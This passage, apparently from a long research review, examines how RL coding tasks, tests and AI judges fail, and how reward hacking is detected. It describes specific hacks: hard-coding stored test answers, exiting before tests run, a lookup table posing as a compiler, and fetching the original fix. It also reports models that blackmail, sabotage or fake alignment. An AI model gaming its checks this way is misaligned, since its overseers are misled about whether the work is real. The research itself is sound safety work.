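The benefit of using three calls depends on whether they miss different faults. If each call independently misses 20% of faulty tasks, all three will miss 0.8% of them. If they all miss the same tasks, the combined miss rate is still 20%.

Models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Such agreement was more common among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) also found that more accurate judges don't necessarily make more independent errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), even two different kinds of judging model made correlated errors. Possible explanations include literal reading and unstated conventions, but the data could not separate them.

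The rule for combining verdicts therefore matters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Yet at least one of the 15 had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions. If any objection is enough to reject a task, a lone correct reviewer whom a majority would overrule can block a flawed task, but a lone mistaken reviewer can also block a sound one.

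Badertdinov and colleagues directly measured how well models detect unclear descriptions, using the labels from the 2024 review of 1,699 tasks. They counted a description as underspecified if the strictest of its three annotators judged it so, and their results imply that about 38% were. With the same basic prompt, eight model configurations detected between 5% and 24% of the underspecified descriptions. The best prompt raised this to 40% for one model. Most of the models' objections were justified, so an objection from such a reviewer is good evidence of a problem, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that a description is clear. Removing every description flagged with the best prompt would reduce the underspecified share only from about 38% to 30%.

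The models' detection rate fell from 24% to 10% when they saw the repair and the tests along with the description. A reviewer who already knows the answer may fill gaps in the question without noticing, much as a reader who has only one meaning in mind overlooks the others. Reflection withheld the original solution from its second round of review to avoid this bias. But the Qwen team found that the repair helped its judge with alignment, so a pipeline may need one reviewer who has seen the solution and another who hasn't.

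These detection rates probably understate what current systems can do. The annotators applied a strict standard, and the models worked only from the text they were given, whereas newer AI judges can explore the whole project. OpenAI used agents of this kind in a later audit of SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark it had recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. An automatic filter flagged 286 of 731 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decisions. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task separately.

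The agent-assisted review counted 200 tasks as broken and the engineers counted 249. OpenAI estimated the true share at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. The two reviews differed most over tests that let incomplete work pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agent-assisted review did so in only 4.1%. These are the tests a policy can exploit. The comparison does not show how many faults the automatic filter missed, because the engineers saw only the tasks it had flagged.

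Reflection's experience suggests that thorough automatic review still misses some faults that show up in training. Its developers removed tasks after seeing new hacks in training runs, and they updated the reward-hacking judge's instructions as more hacks appeared. They found each of these hacks only after a policy had produced it.

People can still check the automatic reviewers by sampling. Reflection had expert annotators look for cases where its automated checks departed from their purpose. A random sample of 400 tasks is enough to estimate the share of faulty ones to within about five percentage points, but it is much less useful for finding rare faults, an objection Ribeiro raised to sampling defects. If one task in a thousand has a particular loophole, a pool of a million tasks would contain about a thousand examples, but a sample of 400 has about a two-in-three chance of including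 none.

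## Does clearer wording help, or must the checker change?

A developer who wants to keep a flawed training task can rewrite its text or change its checker. Two papers from 2026 differ on which to focus on. Both draw on *No Silver Bullet*, a 1986 essay in which the computer scientist Fred Brooks argued that no single advance would make software easy to build.

Sirqueira and Faciroli (2026), in *The Specification Paradox*, favour clearer wording. They argue that as AI systems get better at generating code, tests and documentation, software depends more on well-written specifications. Code becomes easy to produce, so the remaining difficulty is working out what to build. An experienced developer may question a contradictory requirement, but a model may turn it into a plausible program. The same misreading can then spread to the code, the tests and the documentation, and comparing the three would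 not reveal it because they all agree.

Sirqueira and Faciroli argue for this position but do not test it. They cite a study in which GPT-4's accuracy on a regulatory compliance task rose from about 41% to 81% when it saw whole paragraphs instead of isolated sentences, but this is better evidence for providing context than for careful phrasing. They also acknowledge the danger of what they call specification overfitting, where a program does everything the text states without solving the users' problem.

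*The Verification Horizon*, from the Qwen team, argues instead that developers have to keep rebuilding the checker. It treats every checker as an approximation of what people want, and argues that training widens the gap because the policy learns to exploit it. On this view, no fixed reward can stay useful as policies improve. Each kind of checker also has a weakness. Tests are easy to run and fairly hard to fool, but they cover only a small part of what the user wanted. Judging models cover more, but a stronger policy can learn to fool them. Human experts have good coverage and are hard to fool, but they cannot keep up with the volume of training.

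Sirqueira and Faciroli mainly discuss teams that build software with an already trained model, whereas the Qwen team trains models.

### Clearer wording for a cooperative reader

In *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, Onagh and Nayebi (2026) tested how much explicit text helps. Their 72 participants had all taken a course in requirements engineering. Each used ChatGPT-4o to write a short Python program, either to suggest meeting times or to decide whether available resources could cover a set of requests. The task descriptions left many rules unstated.

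A third of the participants could start prompting immediately. Another third first filled in a short template with the goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria, constraints and assumptions. The rest filled in a longer one that also covered invariants (properties that must hold in every valid run), forbidden behaviour, edge cases and tie-breaking rules. The researchers then ran 33 hidden tests on each program.

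| Specification written first | Average failures out of 33 | Invariant tests failed | Tests failed through unsupported assumptions | Participants' estimate of their own pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None required | 21.5 | 93% | 58% | 23 points too high |
| Short template | 19.7 | 85% | 50% | 6 points too high |
| Long template | 11.4 | 31% | 24% | 22 points too low |

The short template reduced failures by 8.7% and the long one by 47.2%, though only one of the 72 programs passed every test. The three groups differed clearly in a simple comparison, but in a regression that also accounted for the task, the long template's advantage was no longer statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

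Onagh and Nayebi point out that the long template changed more than the wording, because it made people plan before they prompted the model. People also received no feedback during the experiment, so the rules they added were their own guesses about what a sensible program would do, and these evidently often matched the test author's. The template probably helped by making people notice choices they would otherwise have unknowingly left to ChatGPT.

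Many failures have little to do with wording. The Qwen team analysed more than half a million exchanges between software engineers and a coding assistant. When the engineers were dissatisfied, a judging model classified 57% of the problems as mistakes in carrying out the request and 21% as misunderstandings of it.

ChatGPT-4o received no reward for passing the hidden tests, so the experiment shows how wording helps a reader with no reason to depart from the instructions. In *ImpossibleBench*, where models could see the tests and try to pass them, stricter wording nearly ended GPT-5's cheating on short problems but reduced it only modestly in large projects.

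### The same reward with a different prompt

Wording can also change what a policy learns from a reward, even when the reward stays the same. In the simplest form of the training update, each rollout changes the model's parameters in proportion to

*A* × ∇ log π(*y* | *x*)

Here *x* is the task statement, *y* is the rollout and *A* is its advantage. π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the policy produces *y* given *x*, and ∇ gives the direction of parameter change that raises the logarithm of that probability fastest. Two rollouts with the same program and the same advantage can therefore change the model differently if it produced them in response to different task statements.

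Suppose a model returns stored answers to the pump tests. If the instructions were to write a working controller, the model disregarded them, and the update may strengthen a general tendency to disregard instructions. If the instructions allowed any program that passes for this exercise, an obedient model could have written the same program. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes this as teaching the model a different association between prompts and behaviour. The formula does not show how far either lesson spreads to other tasks, so researchers have to test that.

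In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that learned to exploit flawed programming tasks. According to Jose and Stastny's summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), these models also began to reason about harmful goals, sabotage safety research and pretend to share their trainers' aims. When the system prompt presented the hacking as acceptable, the models still hacked but did not develop the wider misconduct. Researchers call this technique inoculation prompting. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), one of the papers that introduced it, used instructions such as one to make the given test pass "even if this means not writing a general solution".

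Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 short programming problems with incorrect tests. The prompt hinted at two hacks: ending the program before any test ran and returning stored answers. In the inoculated runs, the prompt also permitted these hacks, in one version by stating that "reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case".

The researchers then placed the trained models in unrelated situations. In one, a model could use blackmail to stop a company from introducing a system to monitor the model. In another, it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. Models that had learned to hack without permission misbehaved more than models that had never learned to hack. Those that had learned with permission misbehaved about as much as those that had never learned.

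Jose and Stastny then tried giving the permission in advance. They trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented hacking as a way for developers to find flaws in their tests, and ran the same reinforcement learning without permission in the prompt. The documents appeared to work, since the model defended hacking even in a debate. But on a combined misalignment score, the runs that learned to hack after training on the documents reached 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for runs with neither documents nor permission. The documents raised misalignment, although the same message in the prompt had lowered it. A larger or more specific set of documents might have done better, and the experiment covers only one model.

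Other evidence on inoculation is less favourable. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) tried the technique at the UK's AI Security Institute. The prompt that asked models to hack gave the highest average rate of misalignment. When discussing the results, they agreed that the low overall rates and wide margins of error made it hard to conclude much.

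*Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined GPT-4.1 models trained on examples of insecure code under the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". An earlier study had found that this prompt reduced misconduct in standard tests, but the models still misbehaved under several other system prompts, including a harmless one. The models were trained on examples rather than through reinforcement learning, but the result suggests that permission may confine misconduct to certain prompts without removing it.

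A developer who permits the hack in the prompt is also accepting it, because the reward still favours it. Jose and Stastny note that such prompts can make models start hacking sooner. Inoculation won't produce a working pump controller, but it may limit the damage from flaws that nobody has found yet.

### Visible tests and hidden ones

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a set of tests can miss when the specification already states the requirement. Its 30 tasks range from a parser for a simple data format (about 1,500 lines in the reference version) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000 lines). The agent receives a specification and visible tests that mostly check one feature at a time. Hidden tests combine the same features, as the specification says users will. The researchers define the reward hacking gap as the pass rate on visible tests minus the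 pass rate on hidden tests.

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap grew with the size of the program. At the 90th percentile (among the worst runs), the gap grew by 27 or 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in lines of code; the paper gives both figures. Size alone predicts the gap poorly, with an R² of 0.21.

In one run, an agent had to write a C compiler. It used an existing compiler to get the right outputs for the visible tests and stored them in a 2,900-line table. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier, the agent had written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept the table because it had the higher visible score. No training took place, which shows that a loose checker can select the wrong program even when the model's parameters never change.

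Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent built features that worked separately but not together. One database program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its parts did not share information about the tables. Calling this reward hacking is a loose use of the term, since the agent may have been unable to finish the job. Weaker models had larger gaps between visible and hidden test scores, as one would expect if lack of skill caused part of the gap.

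*SpecBench* is still evidence against relying on wording alone, because the specification already required the combinations and the gap remained. But adding tests of combinations to the visible set did not always help. It narrowed the gap from 35 points to 9 on the database task but widened it by 25 points on the C compiler, apparently because the agent struggled to satisfy conflicting demands on closely connected code.

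Adding more tests of the same kind can still leave a whole category of cases untested. Zhao and colleagues examined a C compiler of 186,000 lines that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision, using an established suite of over 900 test programs. The compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests in *SpecBench* and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all the difference came from invalid programs that it should have rejected. The established suite tested only valid programs.

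In an earlier experiment, the same group changed what the agents read but not the score that guided them. The researchers periodically asked the agents to review their work for signs of reward hacking. When a review followed every improvement in the score, the hacking rate fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on programs for graphics processors but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on algorithm problems.

### A monitor that changes during training

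The Qwen team changed the reward as well. Tests check only the finished project, so they cannot show whether a policy worked out a repair or copied it. The team had already removed later versions of the code from the projects and blocked internet access where a task did not need it, but the policy still retrieved material containing the solution in about 4% of rollouts. These rollouts passed 72% of the time, against 60% overall, so the tests gave this behaviour an advantage.

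The team added a monitor that checks the record of each rollout, including its commands, network access and edited files, for suspicious patterns such as opening the original repair. A match reduces the reward. After each stretch of training, an AI reviewer looks for new shortcuts in recent rollouts, and the team adds recurring ones to the monitor's list of patterns. The table gives average results on three programming benchmarks, with totals calculated from the other two rows.

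| Outcome | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, with no hack detected | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed, with a hack detected | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The total pass rate fell by almost eight points, so a developer who looked only at the tests would have preferred the policy that hacked.

The same monitor penalized hacks and counted them, so if the policy learned a trick that was not on the monitor's list, the rollout would appear in the first row as a clean pass. Hacking may therefore have fallen by less than the measured drop from 28.57% to 0.56%, and some of the gain in clean passes could come from undetected tricks. Adding new patterns to the list during training reduces this problem but cannot rule it out.

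Most of the hacks that gave the policy an advantage were also ways to obtain a finished repair, and had nothing to do with how the policy interprets the task. A policy that honestly chose the minimum water level would do nothing suspicious while writing its controller, so this monitor would not flag it, and catching the mistake would still require a test with waves.

### Proof that text and tests conflict

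A developer can also check whether the text and the tests agree before the policy attempts the task. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) does this with Lean, a programming language and proof checker. One AI agent reads the task description and the existing code and writes a formal specification. It doesn't see the tests, so it can't copy their errors into the specification. A second agent translates the tests into Lean, and a third connects the two so that Lean can compare them.

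Let *S*(*f*) mean that a program *f* satisfies the formal specification, and *T*(*f*) that it satisfies the formalized tests. A certificate of conflict is a proof that

¬∃*f*: *S*(*f*) ∧ *T*(*f*)

One task requires the web framework Django to write years with four digits, so the year 1 should appear as 0001. An altered test requires 001 instead. The formal specification adds zeros until there are four digits, and Lean calculates 0001 for the year 1, which does not match 001. No program can therefore satisfy both the specification and the altered test.

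Biyani and Dvijotham tried the method on 349 software repairs whose tests they had altered as in *ImpossibleBench*. For comparison, they had GPT-5.6 Sol judge each task directly five times and took the majority verdict. Their method can also report a conflict from running the specification, without a complete proof, or return "inconclusive".

| Method and model | Conflict found | Conflict proved | "No conflict" | Inconclusive | False alarms on the original tasks |
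|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SpecGuard*, GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0% | 51.1% | 8.1% | 34.9% | 6.0% |
| *SpecGuard*, Claude Opus 5 | 70.5% | 47.0% | 4.3% | 25.2% | 3.4% |
| *SpecGuard*, Claude Fable 5 | 72.8% | 49.6% | 6.6% | 20.6% | 4.0% |
| *SpecGuard*, Kimi K3 | 58.5% | 47.9% | 8.6% | 33.0% | 12.0% |
| Direct judgement, GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.2% | none | 39.8% | 0% | 2.3% |

With the same model, direct judgement found slightly more conflicts than *SpecGuard*, but *SpecGuard* wrongly cleared far fewer tasks because it usually returned "inconclusive" when it missed a conflict. A developer who withheld the inconclusive tasks as well as those flagged as conflicted would stop about 92% of the conflicted tasks, but also about 24% of the originals.

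False alarms matter more when conflicts are rare. If one task in ten had a conflict, the GPT-5.6 Sol version would flag 5.7% of all tasks correctly and 5.4% wrongly, so nearly half its warnings would be mistaken. But some of the apparent false alarms may be correct, since reviewers have found faulty tests in the original benchmark too.

Lean guarantees that the proof is valid, but not that the translations it depends on are faithful. Biyani and Dvijotham report that an expert examined 60 certificates and rated 52 as faithful to the task, two as weak and six as spurious. In one case, the connecting code returned "fail" without reading the test's requirements, so the proof would have succeeded for any test.

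Another limit is that a description may not specify the behaviour being tested, which was true of the altered test in 51 of the 349 tasks. In one, the description discussed how to stack matrices, but the alteration changed an expected entry in a matrix product from 6 to 8. Biyani and Dvijotham consider "inconclusive" the right answer in such cases. GPT-5.6 Sol gave that answer 57% of the time and produced a certificate of conflict 32% of the time, presumably by drawing on the existing code or on general knowledge such as how to multiply matrices. If a similar share of the tests in *ImpossibleBench* concern unspecified behaviour, some of the passes it counts as cheating contradicted the original tests but not the text.

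Biyani and Dvijotham also ran the method on 22 real conflicts reported in public software projects. It found nine and proved eight of those, wrongly cleared one task, and returned "inconclusive" for the other twelve.

Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, tried to prevent conflicts between instructions and tests when building their benchmark. Where possible, they drew both from the same existing source, such as a programming language's published definition and its official test suite. In many tasks, they also gave the agent sample tests so it could check its reading of the instructions before being graded on hidden tests. This method suits work that follows an established standard, but is harder to apply to something like a new pump controller, which has no official test suite.

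### Agreement with a loose checker

Even a flawless method of proving that the text and the tests conflict would not detect a loose checker, because the intended program satisfies both. The table below applies this to the pump requirement.

| Tests for the pump controller | Programs that pass | Does the text conflict with the tests? |
|---|---|---|
| Steady water levels only | All four readings, and stored answers | No |
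| Waves, with expected answers based on the root mean square | The root mean square, and stored answers | Only if the formal specification adopts another reading |
| Waves, with expected answers from two authors who disagree | Stored answers only | Yes |

When the tests use steady water levels, they agree with the text under all four readings, so there is no conflict to prove. *SpecGuard* would not detect that there are four readings, because its formal specification gives one answer for each input and the agent that writes it has to choose one reading. If that agent chose the minimum, as the original engineers did, the steady-level tests would agree with its choice. Biyani and Dvijotham state that a "no conflict" verdict certifies nothing, not even that a suitable program exists.

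The second row shows the same limitation in reverse. If the agent chose the mean, Lean could prove a conflict even though the text also allows the root mean square. The proof would correctly show that the tests reject one reading, but not that they contradict the text.

A developer might instead try to prove that some unwanted program passes:

∃*f*: *T*(*f*) ∧ ¬*S*(*f*)

This is nearly always true of a finite set of tests, because a program can store the expected answers and behave wrongly on all other inputs. The proof would therefore reject good test suites as well as bad ones. It would also fail to rule out the dangerous controller if *S* included every reading the text allows, because the minimum is one of those readings.

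A more useful measure is how many plausible mistakes a specification or a set of tests would catch. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) distinguishes soundness (rejecting no valid program) from completeness (rejecting the invalid ones). In these terms, a narrow checker is unsound and a loose one is incomplete. Researchers can estimate completeness by altering correct outputs and counting how many of the altered outputs the specification rejects. One formal specification, for a program that finds the elements two lists share, required every element of the result to appear in both lists and forbade duplicates. A program that always returned an empty list would have satisfied it, although expert reviewers had rated the specification strong.

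This calculation needs correct outputs, and only the user can supply them when a question is unsettled. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a system that generates several programs from one request, looks for inputs for which their outputs differ, and has the user choose the correct output. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of generated code that they correctly evaluated rose from 40% to 84%.

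For the pump controller, such a system might ask whether the pumps should stop after readings of 103, 99.5, 104 and 103 metres. The tank's operator could answer without knowing what a root mean square is, and a developer could then add the answer to both the text and the tests. But the system asks only if the generated programs give different results, so the operator is never asked if the model uses the minimum in every program.
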